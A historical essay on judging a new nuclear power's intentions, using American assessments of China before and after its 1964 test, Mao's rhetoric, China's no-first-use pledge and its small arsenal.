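# Inferring a new actor's intentions from its rhetoric, capabilities and constraints

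## What it means to infer an actor's intentions

When a state or an organisation gains a dangerous capability, others have to judge how it will use it. They can consider what the actor says, what it can do and what constrains it, but these often suggest different conclusions. China's first nuclear test, on 16 October 1964, is a useful case because American officials recorded their expectations of China beforehand, and these can be compared with the decades of Chinese conduct that followed. A similar question now arises about the companies and states that build advanced AI systems.

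News of China's nuclear test reached the White House during a meeting about the change of government in Moscow, according to the CIA's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964). American officials already thought of China as aggressive and expansionist. It had attacked India in 1962, kept threatening to invade Taiwan, and backed North Vietnam and North Korea, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). Its leader, Mao Zedong, had for years spoken lightly of nuclear war. Yet on the day of the test, the Government of the People's Republic of China (1964) coupled its announcement with a pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. By then it was clear that China would get a bomb. A month earlier, the CIA's director, John McCone (1964), had noted in a *Memorandum for the Record* that Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, said the date of the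 test did not matter to him, since he knew the test was inevitable and knew of no political action he would take on learning the date. But nobody in Washington knew how China would behave once it had the weapon.

*The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) dates the official start of China's nuclear weapons programme to 15 January 1955. The historian William Burr judges in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (2014) that the Taiwan Strait crisis that year was central to Mao's decision. The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to supply a prototype bomb and technical papers, but withdrew the offer in June 1959. China continued alone and code-named its first device 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reported that President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers tentatively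 decided on 15 September 1964 against an unprovoked American strike on the programme. On 29 September, Rusk told the press that a test might come soon, and China exploded its device on 16 October. China first tested a hydrogen bomb on 28 December 1966 and completed that effort with a further test on 17 June 1967.

### Intentions, motives and means

An intention is what an actor plans to do. The plan is nearly always conditional, and scholars include the condition in their definitions. *Identifying intentions* (Rostoks, 2017) presents several of these definitions. Robert Jervis (1976) defines intentions as the actions an actor will take under given circumstances, and Sebastian Rosato defines them as the actions a state plans to take under certain circumstances. David Edelstein includes the state's ambitions and what it will give up to achieve them.

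An actor's intentions can mean the actions it "will undertake", in Jervis's wording, or those it "plans to take", in Rosato's. Suppose a leader plans to hold fire in a crisis but would in fact panic and shoot. That leader intends to shoot in Jervis's sense but not in Rosato's. Rosato's sense is easier to work with because a plan exists now and may leave traces, but neighbours ultimately care about what the leader would actually do.

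An intention also differs from a motive, an aspiration, a capability and a doctrine, as China in 1964 illustrates. China's motive for wanting a bomb, as Mao told the Politburo in 1956, was not to be bullied, but that motive would fit both a plan to keep a few weapons for retaliation and a plan to threaten the neighbours with them. Its aspirations, in the government's statement of 16 October, were much larger: the destruction of all nuclear weapons and the victory of oppressed peoples everywhere. Nobody could predict from these what Chinese forces would do in the next crisis. Its capability was a single tested device, and its doctrine was a one-sentence solemn pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Rostoks would also distinguish policy from intention, because intentions come earlier and drive policies.

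Sometimes an actor has no long-term plan to infer, and could not itself say what it intends to do in twenty years. Discussing more recent Chinese statements, the Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* argues that the party gives general guidance, that the bureaucracy turns this guidance into plans within its own constraints, and that the party has probably not settled on precise goals for dates beyond the current five-year cycle.

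The evidence includes rhetoric, declared doctrine, posture and constraints. Rhetoric is public speech meant to influence an audience, whether or not the speaker plans to act on it. For example, the Chinese government repeated in a statement on the day of the test that the atom bomb was "a paper tiger". Declared doctrine is an actor's formal public statement of how and when it will use a capability, such as the no-first-use pledge in the same Chinese statement. Posture is how an actor actually builds, deploys and controls its forces. The Chinese government used posture to infer American intentions when it pointed to American submarines carrying nuclear missiles in the Taiwan Strait. A constraint is anything that makes an action impossible, difficult or damaging to the actor. In May 1963, Burr records, analysts at the State Department's intelligence bureau expected China to avoid rash military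 action because it was weak, because the United States might retaliate with nuclear weapons, and because it could not count on Soviet support.

Mirror-imaging is the fault of assuming that another actor sees and weighs a situation as the observer would. American officials expected China to test a plutonium device, as earlier nuclear powers had done, but it tested one that used enriched uranium. Mirror-imaging wasn't the only basis for their expectation, since American aircraft had photographed a Chinese reactor that seemed to confirm it. The habit doesn't always mislead. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, knew no more than his colleagues about the plant that was producing the uranium, but he knew that the Chinese had put up a 325-foot tower at the test site. The National Security Archive, citing an interview with him, reports that he was certain they would not have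 gone to that trouble unless a test was near. His estimate of 1 October was off by fifteen days, while the CIA, doubting that China had enough nuclear material, expected no test until after the end of the year. Whiting too was assuming that Chinese officials weighed effort much as he would have, but he also had the advantage of reasoning from something expensive to build. Theorists call a pledge cheap talk because an actor can make one without spending anything. They call an action a costly signal when it requires spending that an actor with other plans would be less willing to do.

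### Expansionist, opportunistic and status quo actors

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo sorts long-term political intentions into three categories in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). An expansionist state is determined to extend its power and influence beyond its borders. A status quo state wants only to keep its relative position. An opportunistic state would like the distribution of power to change in its favour but does not actively seek this. It may have plans to seize a chance if one arises, but it does not act on them when it expects heavy losses.

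The opportunistic state is the hardest of these to identify, because it behaves like a status quo state while heavily constrained. In a hypothetical case, an observer begins by thinking the three categories equally likely. Over ten years under heavy constraint, an expansionist state would have a one in five chance of keeping quiet, while the other two would certainly keep quiet. After ten quiet years, the observer should lower the probability of an expansionist state from 33 to about 9 per cent. The opportunistic and status quo states would each be about 45 per cent likely, and another ten quiet years would still leave them equally likely.

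An observer could tell them apart by seeing their contingent plans, which states guard closely, or by watching the opportunistic state move once the constraint loosens, but by then it is too late for the knowledge to be of much use. Yarhi-Milo's definition also depends on how high the cost appears to the state, so a state that misjudges its opponent's resolve may move while the opponent still believes the constraint is firm.

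Many of the Americans who expected caution from China were describing something close to an opportunistic state. The intelligence bureau's analysts who did not expect rash action also thought that China might probe, politically and militarily, wherever it saw vulnerabilities. They thought China was weak and careful, but not content.

The categories sort states by what they want to change, which limits their use when the question is about a weapon. A state may want to change one thing and keep another, and it can pursue ambitious goals very carefully. China openly wanted to break the nuclear monopoly and take Taiwan, but neither goal is enough to tell whether it would ever fire a nuclear weapon to get its way. Judgements of a state's intentions also depend on who is making them. In a note published with Zhang's article, the historian Nicola Leveringhaus describes how Taiwan, Japan and India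 criticised the test while many governments in Asia and Africa welcomed the bomb as in some sense their own.

### Why a new actor is harder to read

Unlike an old adversary, a new actor has no record with the capability in question, so observers look to another actor's record. American planners did this at a lunch on 17 September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, and Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff wrote up the argument the next day. Henry Rowen, of the Defense Department, used the Soviet Union as his guide, as its power had grown enormously in the fifteen years since its first test. Robert Johnson, of the State Department, thought the analogy weak because China was much less advanced than the Soviet Union had been in 1949. China's use of conventional force in Korea and later in India was some evidence of how it might behave, but the dispute was over whether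 the bomb would change that pattern.

An actor's capability also changes while others are studying it. On the day of the test, President Johnson (1964), in *Statement by the President on the First Chinese Nuclear Device*, told reporters that it takes many years and great effort to get from a first device to a stockpile of reliable weapons with the means to deliver them. This was sound as a general statement, but Zhang shows that even the builders predicted their own pace poorly. In November 1964 the responsible minister told Premier Zhou Enlai that a hydrogen bomb would probably take three to five years, and the following February the ministry set 1968 as its target. The first test came in December 1966. An estimate of what a state will do with one crude device may be a poor guide to what it will do with a hundred missiles, and if the state is opportunistic, its growing capability itself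 loosens the constraint on it.

Getting the weapon may change an actor's aims, and the planners at the lunch disagreed about how. Rowen feared that China might become even more adventurous than the Soviet Union had been, and suggested that the first Soviet test might have affected Stalin's decision to launch the Korean War. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, held that "with nuclear weapons comes caution". He argued that the Soviet Union had advanced less after its first test than before, and had been more careful in the Berlin crisis of 1959–61 than in that of 1948–49. China would also have to worry that the United States might now be readier to use nuclear weapons against it in a local conflict. Both men drew evidence from the Soviet Union, and a single case can easily support opposite conclusions. Mao's own words partly support each view. In instructions that his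 minister passed on in January 1965, he said that the bombs would be few, and that they would scare enemies and embolden China.

### The two errors and what they cost

Some scholars doubt that intentions can be inferred reliably at all. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable basis for judging its intentions, and that competition among states will therefore remain the norm. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*, disagree. Part of their answer, as Rostoks reports it, is that a state should cooperate once it is confident enough that the other side means to reciprocate, and that this threshold does not have to be near certainty. This seems the better way to frame the matter, because an observer who considers intentions unknowable still has to choose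 a policy, and assuming the worst has drawbacks too.

The observer can go wrong by missing a real threat or by seeing one that doesn't exist. In the first case, Rostoks points out, the attack or pressure catches the observer unprepared. In the second, relations with a state that meant no harm spiral downwards, or the observer starts a preventive war against it.

How sure an observer should be before acting depends on the size of these losses. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the loss from leaving a real threat unopposed, and *A* the loss from acting against a harmless actor. If acting removes the threat completely, it makes sense when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *L*). If *L* is three times as large as *A*, a probability above 25 per cent is enough. Most arguments for acting early rest on this arithmetic, but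 the result depends on how well action works. If acting averts only a third of the loss, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. By Komer's account, the planners at the lunch disagreed about how much an attack would achieve. Rowen, who made the case for bombing China's nuclear plants, expected a delay of two to five years and thought the attack would also deter China from rebuilding. Robert Johnson answered that a single attack would cause only some delay, and that repeating it would be very difficult.

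An observer who guards against mistaking a fearful state for an aggressor tends to become more prone to the opposite error, and vice versa. Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* is the source of two models of how wars begin, which course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare present as opposites. In both, a state wrongly expects a policy to make the other side comply, and the policy leads to war. In the spiral model, the policy is a threat to a state that is mainly afraid and responds by arming further. In the deterrence model, it is a concession to an aggressor, who takes it as a sign of weakness. An observer who is unsure of the other side's intentions therefore cannot assume that either toughness or mildness is the safe choice.

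An observer who misses a real threat also learns of the error when the attack comes, whereas one who has threatened or bombed a harmless state may never learn of it, because that state is now hostile and appears to confirm the original judgement. Even long afterwards, it is hard to check whether a judgement was right. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on British and American assessments of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, but did not try to say whether the assessments were right, because she would first have had to establish what the German and Soviet leaders believed their own intentions to be.

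## What China said about nuclear war and what it did

Most Chinese archives on nuclear policy are still closed, but historians have Soviet records of what Mao told other communist leaders, memoirs by officials who worked for him, and some of the party's internal instructions. They can use these to compare what China told the world about nuclear war with what its leaders said among themselves and what its forces did.

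### The paper tiger

Mao called the atom bomb a paper tiger on 6 August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, in an interview with Anna Louise Strong, a sympathetic American journalist. They spoke in Yan'an, the communists' base in north-west China. His party had no means of building a bomb and was fighting a civil war against Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, who had American support. Strong asked what would happen if the United States bombed the Soviet Union from Iceland, Okinawa and China. Mao (1946), in *Talk with the American Correspondent Anna Louise Strong*, replied that American reactionaries used the bomb to scare people, and that it looked terrible but was not. He also called it "a weapon of mass slaughter", but said that people decide the outcome of a war, not one or two new weapons. In the same answer he called the tsar, Hitler and Chiang paper tigers too. His point was that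 a frightening enemy can still lose, and he did not deny that the bomb would kill a great many people.

The gist of Mao's remark is well established, but its exact wording is less certain. Strong printed her own version in the American journal Amerasia, as China Daily (2021) shows, and the party kept using the phrase "paper tiger" for decades. However, the standard text comes from the party's own edition of Mao's works, and China Daily mentions that it was hard to find an English equivalent for the phrase during the interview. The evidence for a harsher remark is much weaker. Strong claimed that Mao told her, in a farewell talk some months later, that only childish people believed the talk of atomic war and that the bomb's "birth also finished its life". TIME printed this from a correspondent who was making fun of her.

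### Half of mankind

Mao made his most alarming statement in Moscow on 18 November 1957, to delegates from more than sixty communist parties. Two versions of it survive. *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (Mao, 1957) is from the Russian record, which a Moscow publisher printed in 2013. In it, Mao asks how many people a future war would kill. He suggests a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, then says this is probably too few. He calls the prospect very scary, but adds that "it would not be that bad even if it were a half". He had argued the point with Nehru, the Indian prime minister. He reasoned that half of mankind would remain, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would be socialist, and the population would recover in fifty or a hundred years.

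Mao later edited the speech for publication, and the published version, *Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives* (Mao, 1957), is milder. He cut the words "not that bad" and "very scary" and replaced Nehru's name with "a foreign statesman". In the published version, half of mankind dies only "if the worst came to the worst", and Mao says that China is still building its economy and desires peace. The rest of the argument is the same in both versions, including the estimate of deaths, the socialist world afterwards, and the condition that the imperialists start the war. In both, Mao also says that the communist countries must strive for fifteen years of peace.

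There is little doubt that Mao told the meeting that mankind could survive a nuclear war and that socialism would gain from it. It is less certain that he said the death of half the world would not be so bad. The Russian record is a translation of an improvised speech and contains slips. For example, it has Chinese troops in Korea breaking through by 311 kilometres, while the edited Chinese text has 21. An interpreter could also have coarsened the sentence about half of mankind. But the editing removed Nehru's name too, so it seems more likely that Mao said something of the kind and later thought better of it.

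Mao was speaking about surviving an attack, and about weapons that other countries held. China, he said, had only hand grenades. He also boasted throughout the speech. He claimed that the West had fallen behind for good, and that China might raise its steel output from 5.2 million tons to 40 million in fifteen years. He even asked whether he was an adventurist. An observer could fairly discount some of his figures on nuclear war as more boasting. It was still reasonable to worry about a leader who could speak so calmly of more than a billion deaths, because someone who fears war less than others do may take risks that they would avoid.

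In the edited text, Mao also says that communists should despise their enemies strategically but take them seriously tactically. He compares this to a banquet, which a guest can be sure of finishing but must still eat one mouthful at a time. Anyone who followed this rule would talk contemptuously about American power in general but handle it carefully in each particular case. Mao's private instructions during a crisis the following year are a good test of whether he followed it.

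### The quarrel with Moscow

Few people outside the meeting knew the Moscow speech in full. *All Reactionaries Are Paper Tigers* (Mao, 1957), the extract in Mao's Selected Works, begins after the passage on war, and China published the whole speech only in 1985. A Chinese government spokesman quoted the passage on war in a statement of 1 September 1963, in reply to Soviet charges. The idea had already reached the public in another form through *Long Live Leninism*, a long article published in the party's journal Red Flag on 16 April 1960. The article attacked the Yugoslav leader Tito and other "modern revisionists" who said nuclear weapons had changed the nature of politics. The English text at the Marxists Internet Archive says that China opposes imperialist wars because they would impose enormous sacrifices. It adds that if the imperialists imposed those sacrifices anyway, they "would be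 rewarded", and the victorious people would soon create, on the debris of imperialism, a civilisation thousands of times higher than capitalism.

By 1963 China and the Soviet Union were quarrelling openly. In an open letter of 14 July (also at the Marxists Internet Archive), the Soviet Communist Party quoted the sentence about the higher civilisation but left out the condition before it. It then told readers that the Chinese meant to reach their beautiful future by unleashing a war, on the corpses of hundreds of millions. The Chinese article contains no such proposal. Both sides printed their texts, so the wording is certain, and anyone could have found the missing condition by reading the original.

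The People's Daily, the Chinese party's newspaper, denied the charge and accused Moscow of slandering Mao (quoted in Taiwan Today). In *Moscow and Arms Control*, Clemens (1965) warned that both sides of the quarrel distorted and exaggerated, and gave China's supposed indifference to a nuclear holocaust as an example. In September 1963 even Khrushchev rejected his own side's draft reply to Beijing as unsuitable and complained of its low level of bickering (Khrushchev 1963, *Comments of N.S. Khrushchev (Concerning a Statement of China)*).

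The Soviet account nevertheless spread. Burr describes a March 1963 CIA bulletin that reported a statement, apparently by a Soviet official, that Chinese leaders expected a nuclear war to destroy capitalism and leave Chinese survivors to build a new world. This is close to what Mao had said in 1957, but it leaves out who would start the war. An official in Washington who met the idea in Soviet speeches, the press and an intelligence bulletin might have counted three sources when there was only one, China's rival the Soviet Union.

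### The statement of 16 October 1964

On the day of its first nuclear test, the Chinese government presented the bomb as self-defence against American nuclear blackmail. Much of its case concerned the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. The Chinese government called the treaty a fraud that protected the three powers' monopoly, and pointed out that the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests since. It said China would not have needed nuclear weapons if the world had agreed to destroy them all, a claim that was unlikely to be tested. China had decided its position on a test ban well before the treaty existed. Burr cites a report from October 1961 in which Luo Ruiqing, the chief of the Chinese general staff, said that his country would not let a ban "cheat" it out of an arsenal.

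The government then said its reason for building nuclear weapons was neither a belief in their omnipotence nor a plan to use them. Its unusually broad pledge never to use them first applied "at any time and under any circumstances", with no exception for a conventional invasion of China or a war over Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory. The pledge also implicitly rules out a nuclear attack on a country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

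China gave up very little in October 1964 by pledging not to use nuclear weapons first. It had tested one device and had no missile to carry a warhead, so it could not have gained anything by striking the United States first. Either a cautious or a reckless government would have been willing to make the same promise. The pledge became better evidence of China's intentions as its forces grew and its leaders kept repeating it. *China remains committed to 'no first use' principle* (Wood and Wu, 2024) reports that they still upheld it sixty years after the test. However, nobody can force China to keep the pledge, and no foreign inspector could verify a plan to honour it.

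The statement ended by calling for a summit of all countries to discuss the complete destruction of nuclear weapons. Premier Zhou Enlai sent the proposal to heads of government the next day, according to the Press' *Appeal by China* (1964). As a first step, the nuclear powers and those about to join them would promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other, against countries without them, or against nuclear-free zones. These terms suited China very well, because it would have given up almost nothing, while the United States would have lost the threat it relied on to protect several of its allies. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs points out that China had made the proposal before, so it was more than an afterthought to the test. The Chinese leaders may have sincerely wanted disarmament and still have known that nobody would accept the proposal.

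Other lines in the statement must have sounded less reassuring abroad. The government said that a Chinese bomb was a great encouragement to revolutionary peoples in their struggles, and that China firmly supported them. The no-first-use pledge did not rule out Chinese backing for guerrilla wars in Asia, so it would not have reassured a reader who feared such backing.

### The shelling of 1958

China had already been through a nuclear crisis before it had nuclear weapons. On 23 August 1958 its artillery began shelling Jinmen (Quemoy), a small Nationalist-held island just off the Chinese coast, and it fired several hundred thousand shells over two months. The United States, which had a defence treaty with Taiwan, sent more warships. Wu Lengxi, who ran China's news agency and edited the People's Daily, attended the leaders' meetings so that Mao could give him instructions for the press. The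 Cold War International History Project has published his memoir of these weeks.

The instructions to the press differed from what Mao told his colleagues. Privately, he expected no world war, thought international tension was useful because it roused people against the imperialists, and acknowledged that the shelling was China's turn to create tension. The press was to keep warning of a world war, call for less tension, and blame the Americans for it. This time the public line was more peaceable than the private one. Mao added that the newspapers could use fiery language within limits.

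Mao was careful about the fighting itself. On 25 August he told the leadership that the shelling was a probe. His concern was whether the United States would fight for Jinmen, not the 95,000 Nationalist troops on the island. The American treaty with Taiwan did not clearly commit the United States to defend Jinmen, and he thought China had to be "doubly cautious". On 4 September the leaders decided against an immediate landing. They claimed territorial waters twelve miles wide to keep American ships away, but Mao said that if a ship came inside them, the batteries might give a warning before firing. Talks with the Americans were about to resume in Warsaw. On 6 October the government published an appeal for a peaceful settlement, which Mao had drafted, and the siege eased.

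Wu's memoir appeared in 1994, long after the events, and the project's editors note that the material does not come directly from Chinese archives. But its account of Mao's caution matches China's visible conduct, since China did not land on Jinmen and avoided a direct clash with American forces. Still, Mao had chosen to start the crisis, against a nuclear power, partly to test its nerve. The Soviet leaders were worried enough to send their foreign minister to Beijing, and Clemens writes that Moscow refused to support China's "perilous moves". An observer in 1958 would have been right to forecast that China would provoke a crisis but avoid war with the United States.

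### A small arsenal, slowly built

China does not publish the size of its arsenal, so the warhead figures below are rounded from estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen in *Global Nuclear Weapons Inventories, 1945–2010* (2010). The missile ranges are approximate.

| Year | Warheads | Longest-range missile | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 1 test device | None | Nothing |
| 1966 | 20 | DF-2A, 1,250 km | Japan |
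| 1971 | 100 | DF-3, 2,700 km | American bases in the Philippines |
| 1981 | 200 | DF-5, 12,000 km (two missiles) | The continental United States |
| 2000 | 230 | DF-5, 12,000 km (about twenty missiles) | The continental United States |

Johnson said on the day of the first test that nobody should overestimate its military significance, and for a long time he was right. China dropped a nuclear bomb from an aircraft in May 1965, and in October 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory, putting its own population at risk. But the United States had about 31,000 warheads by then, and China needed another fifteen years to deploy a missile that could reach the American mainland. China carried out 45 nuclear tests in all before it announced a moratorium in July 1996, compared with more than a thousand by the United States.

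China also kept its forces in a condition that made a surprise attack difficult. Mark Stokes, in *China's Nuclear Warhead Storage and Handling System* (2010), concluded from open sources that the military stored most warheads at a central depot in the Qinling mountains, away from the missiles, and kept only small numbers at the missile bases. Crews would have had to collect and fit the warheads before a launch, and the older missiles also needed hours of fuelling. Stokes's evidence is better for recent decades than for the 1960s. This posture suits a country that expects to strike second, though it left China's weapons exposed to a first strike for more than thirty years.

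### Why the words were so much bolder

A nuclear threat works only on people who fear it. If Chinese leaders had seemed terrified of nuclear war, the United States could have made them give way without firing anything, so a leader without a bomb had good reason to appear unimpressed. This explanation fits the paper-tiger line. In 1946 Mao said Americans used the bomb to frighten people, and the 1960 article mocked those who spread terror of it. The explanation also fits a change of tone that Clemens describes. In January 1958 a Chinese military training programme was preparing for atomic bombs and guided missiles, apparently hoping the Soviet Union would supply them. By mid-year that hope seems to have faded, and official statements held that men, rather than technology, decided modern wars.

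If weakness was the reason, the talk should have softened once China had its own bomb, but it did so only in part. Powell (1965), in *Great Powers and Atomic Bombs are "Paper Tigers"*, found that the official press still called both the bomb and the great powers paper tigers after the test, and remarked that this looked illogical in a country that gave its own nuclear programme the highest priority. But when the American journalist Edgar Snow asked Mao about the paper tiger in January 1965, Mao called it a figure of speech and said that of course the bomb could kill people.

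The Moscow speech fits this explanation less well, because a bluff has to reach the people it is meant to impress, and Mao was addressing allies. When the Chinese government quoted the passage on war in 1963, it was answering Moscow. Clemens thinks instead that Soviet successes with long-range missiles and satellites in 1957 had convinced Mao that the communist side was now stronger and could press the West harder in selected places under the protection of Soviet weapons. On this reading, Mao was sincerely telling his allies to be less afraid. The shelling of Jinmen nine months later supports this. The speech was quite a good guide to Mao's willingness to provoke the United States, but a poor one to how China would use a nuclear weapon.

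China's rivalry with Moscow for leadership of the world's revolutionaries explains the polemics of 1960 to 1963, when China needed to look bolder than the Soviet Union. It cannot explain the 1946 interview, and it is a doubtful explanation for the 1957 speech, in which Mao told the other communist parties that their movement needed a leader and that the Soviet Union was that leader.

Raising morale at home was certainly part of the purpose of Mao's rhetoric. He recalled in 1957 that when he spoke to Strong, he had been worried about the civil war and many of his comrades had doubted they could win it. In August 1958 he told the leadership that people who dwelt on every danger would collapse under the pressure. The Cold War International History Project's editors connect the tension over Taiwan with the Great Leap Forward, the mass mobilisation campaign that Mao was then launching. Peking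 Review (1958) reprinted his paper-tiger sayings that November, alongside a boast that Chinese industrial output in the first half of 1958 was 34 per cent higher than a year earlier. The magazine was for foreign readers, however, so it is weak evidence of a domestic purpose. Morale at home also poorly explains the Moscow speech, which Mao gave to foreign communists.

### Preference or poverty

China may have shown nuclear restraint only because it was poor. *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970*, a Soviet history hostile to China, puts the country's share of world industrial production at 4 per cent, and China was poor enough that even a hostile writer had little need to exaggerate. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Chinese Nuclear Strategic Policies, 1958-1972* (2012), which summarises a 1973 report by W. W. Whitson, Mao's faction saw the nuclear programme in terms of ideology, while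 Liu Shaoqi's weighed its cost to the economy. Limited money and technology are enough to explain why China had so few long-range nuclear weapons until about 1980.

Economic constraints are a weaker explanation for China's small arsenal between 1980 and 2000, when the economy grew about sixfold but the estimated number of warheads rose by little more than a tenth. M. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), conclude that the main reason was Chinese leaders' beliefs. Mao and his successor Deng Xiaoping thought that nuclear weapons were useful for deterring a nuclear attack and resisting blackmail, and that a few that could survive an attack would be enough. Fravel and Medeiros add that politics and organisation also held back new thinking about strategy inside the armed forces. This complicates their case, because an army that isn't free to propose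 a larger force may look much like one that doesn't want it. The neutron bomb, a weapon designed for the battlefield, is a further sign that China's restraint was a choice. Chinese scientists had developed and tested one by the end of the 1980s, at considerable expense, but China is not known to have deployed it.

Some evidence for a preference dates from the programme's early years. *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), by John Lewis and Xue Litai, reproduces guidelines that the party's Central Military Commission adopted in 1958, the year of the shelling. In them, the commission told officials that China was developing nuclear weapons to warn its enemies against attacking it, not to attack them. The guidelines were internal, so the commission had less reason to tailor them to foreigners, and they came six years before the public pledge. They were not a war plan. According to Lewis and Xue, China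 began the programme in response to American nuclear threats and only much later thought in detail about how to use the weapons.

China's practice of storing warheads away from missiles is harder to interpret. It is consistent with the pledge, but a government that feared accidents, or did not wholly trust its own army during the upheavals of the 1960s, might have done the same. China was cautious with its own nuclear weapons but not in everything, since it fought Soviet troops on their shared border in 1969 and later helped Pakistan build a bomb.

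The US Defense Department estimated that China had in the low 200s of nuclear warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024. Commercial satellite images from 2021 showed three large new fields of missile silos. This growth suggests that China had kept its arsenal small more because of circumstances and particular leaders' beliefs than because of any permanent preference, but it is not evidence that the leaders of 1964 secretly planned a large one.

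## How American analysts read China before and after the 1964 test

American officials had to judge what China would do with a bomb before most of this record existed. In 1963 they had Mao's reported speeches, China's conduct in Korea, the Taiwan Strait and India, one batch of secret Chinese army papers, and photographs from spy planes and satellites. President Kennedy and several of his advisers thought a nuclear China might be intolerable. Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, had access to much the same evidence but concluded that the bomb would change Chinese military behaviour very little.

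### The case for alarm

Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, trace Kennedy's worry through declassified papers. In January 1963 his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would upset world politics intolerably. Later that month Kennedy told the National Security Council that his main purpose in the test ban talks with Moscow was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. He expected the Chinese to be America's chief antagonists from the late 1960s on. William Foster, head of the government's arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear plants.

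Officials made parts of the case for alarm at different times, and the parts fit together quite well, though no single paper seems to set out the whole case. Specialists at the CIA and the State Department thought Soviet leaders were more responsible than Chinese ones about the danger of nuclear escalation. A 1961 State Department report predicted that a Chinese test would make Asian governments think more highly of China's power and loosen their ties with Washington. CIA analysts feared that rivals would build their own bombs, and that each new nuclear state would raise the chance of "irrational and desperate action" in a crisis. An attack would also be easiest before the first test, because once China had a stockpile, an attacker would have to destroy bombers and missile sites as well as a few factories.

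Even a perfectly cautious China could have frightened its neighbours and led India to build a bomb, as some feared. This is the best reason to think Kennedy's alarm was more than a naive reading of Mao's speeches, and it explains why evidence of Chinese caution did not reassure everyone.

Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, wrote to Kennedy the day after the January meeting. He proposed an understanding with Moscow that would give each side something it badly wanted. The Soviet Union would be sure that West Germany had no nuclear weapons, and the two powers together could "compel China to stop nuclear development", if necessary by threatening to destroy the plants. Paul Nitze at the Pentagon then asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how China might be made to accept a test ban. Their reply in April listed measures ranging from diplomatic pressure and blockade to a South Korean invasion of North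 Korea and a tactical nuclear strike on a Chinese target. But General Curtis LeMay, a hawk who signed the covering memorandum, called overt force unrealistic because China might sign a treaty under duress and then break it, and an American attack without Soviet approval could easily escalate. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, point out that the Chiefs still overrated Moscow's influence over Beijing.

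Harriman raised the subject with Khrushchev in Moscow that July but made no progress. Khrushchev said that a nuclear China would become more restrained, and that whoever lacked such weapons "was the one who shouted the loudest". He had reason to play down the danger, since he could hardly plot with Washington against another communist state, but his forecast was good.

Planning continued in September 1963, when Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids on the nuclear plants. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could be flown as far as Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, without being shot down, and said he wanted no repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead. Bundy later described this as talk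 rather than serious planning, but Burr and Richelson show that it went well beyond talk. They also show that the administration was exploring force before anyone had thoroughly analyzed what a Chinese bomb would do.

### Robert Johnson's argument

Robert Johnson of the State Department's Policy Planning Council wrote that analysis with help from officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and other agencies. His first draft, in June 1963, ran to more than 200 pages. In October he circulated a version about half as long, *A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability* (1963). The group broadly agreed with this version, but Kennedy probably never saw it.

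Johnson reasoned that American nuclear forces could reach all of China, while China would be unable to reach the United States for many years. As its forces grew, China could do significant damage to American bases in Asia, but the United States could destroy China as a modern state. He tested this against a RAND study's generous assumption that China had a hundred weapons, could deliver them effectively and struck first. Slightly strengthened American forces in the Pacific could still destroy enough of what China had left to remove it as a serious threat.

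Johnson expected China's first nuclear weapons to sit on a few airfields or exposed missile sites, where an enemy could destroy them on the ground. This would give the United States a new reason to strike the mainland, and Chinese leaders would have to assume that any major aggression might bring an attack on the weapons. He thought this could make China more careful about starting or exploiting crises.

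The argument so far is general, and it applies to China only if Chinese leaders saw the imbalance and minded being destroyed. Mao's remarks about half of mankind had made people doubt the second point, and an analyst who simply assumed it would be mirror-imaging. Johnson therefore turned to China's record. China had been prudent in using force and was very sensitive to any sign that the United States might attack the mainland. He also listed China's own political reasons for restraint. A Chinese nuclear attack would drive China's Asian neighbours together, might lead Japan to rearm seriously, and would ruin its hopes of leading the world's revolutionaries.

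Johnson explained China's bellicose statements by what he called a "double standard". China was urging the Soviet Union, as the stronger communist state, to be more militant, while recognising that China itself was too weak to risk an aggressive policy. Johnson believed that the two countries differed little in their willingness to risk a major war by invading a neighbour, but that China thought it less likely than Moscow did that support for guerrillas, or a small action on a border, would grow into a nuclear war.

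This explanation is attractive, and it fits the shelling of 1958, when China provoked a crisis and then took care to avoid fighting Americans. The risk is that an analyst can use a double standard to explain away any threatening statement. But the explanation can be tested, because it predicts that China will behave more cautiously than it advises others to, and will keep doing so when its own forces are at stake.

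Johnson concluded from this that Chinese first use was "exceedingly unlikely" unless the mainland came under serious attack. He thought the bomb's only direct military value to China would be to deter such an attack. He also saw a significant possibility that China would use nuclear weapons against the Nationalists if they invaded the mainland from Taiwan and seriously threatened the regime.

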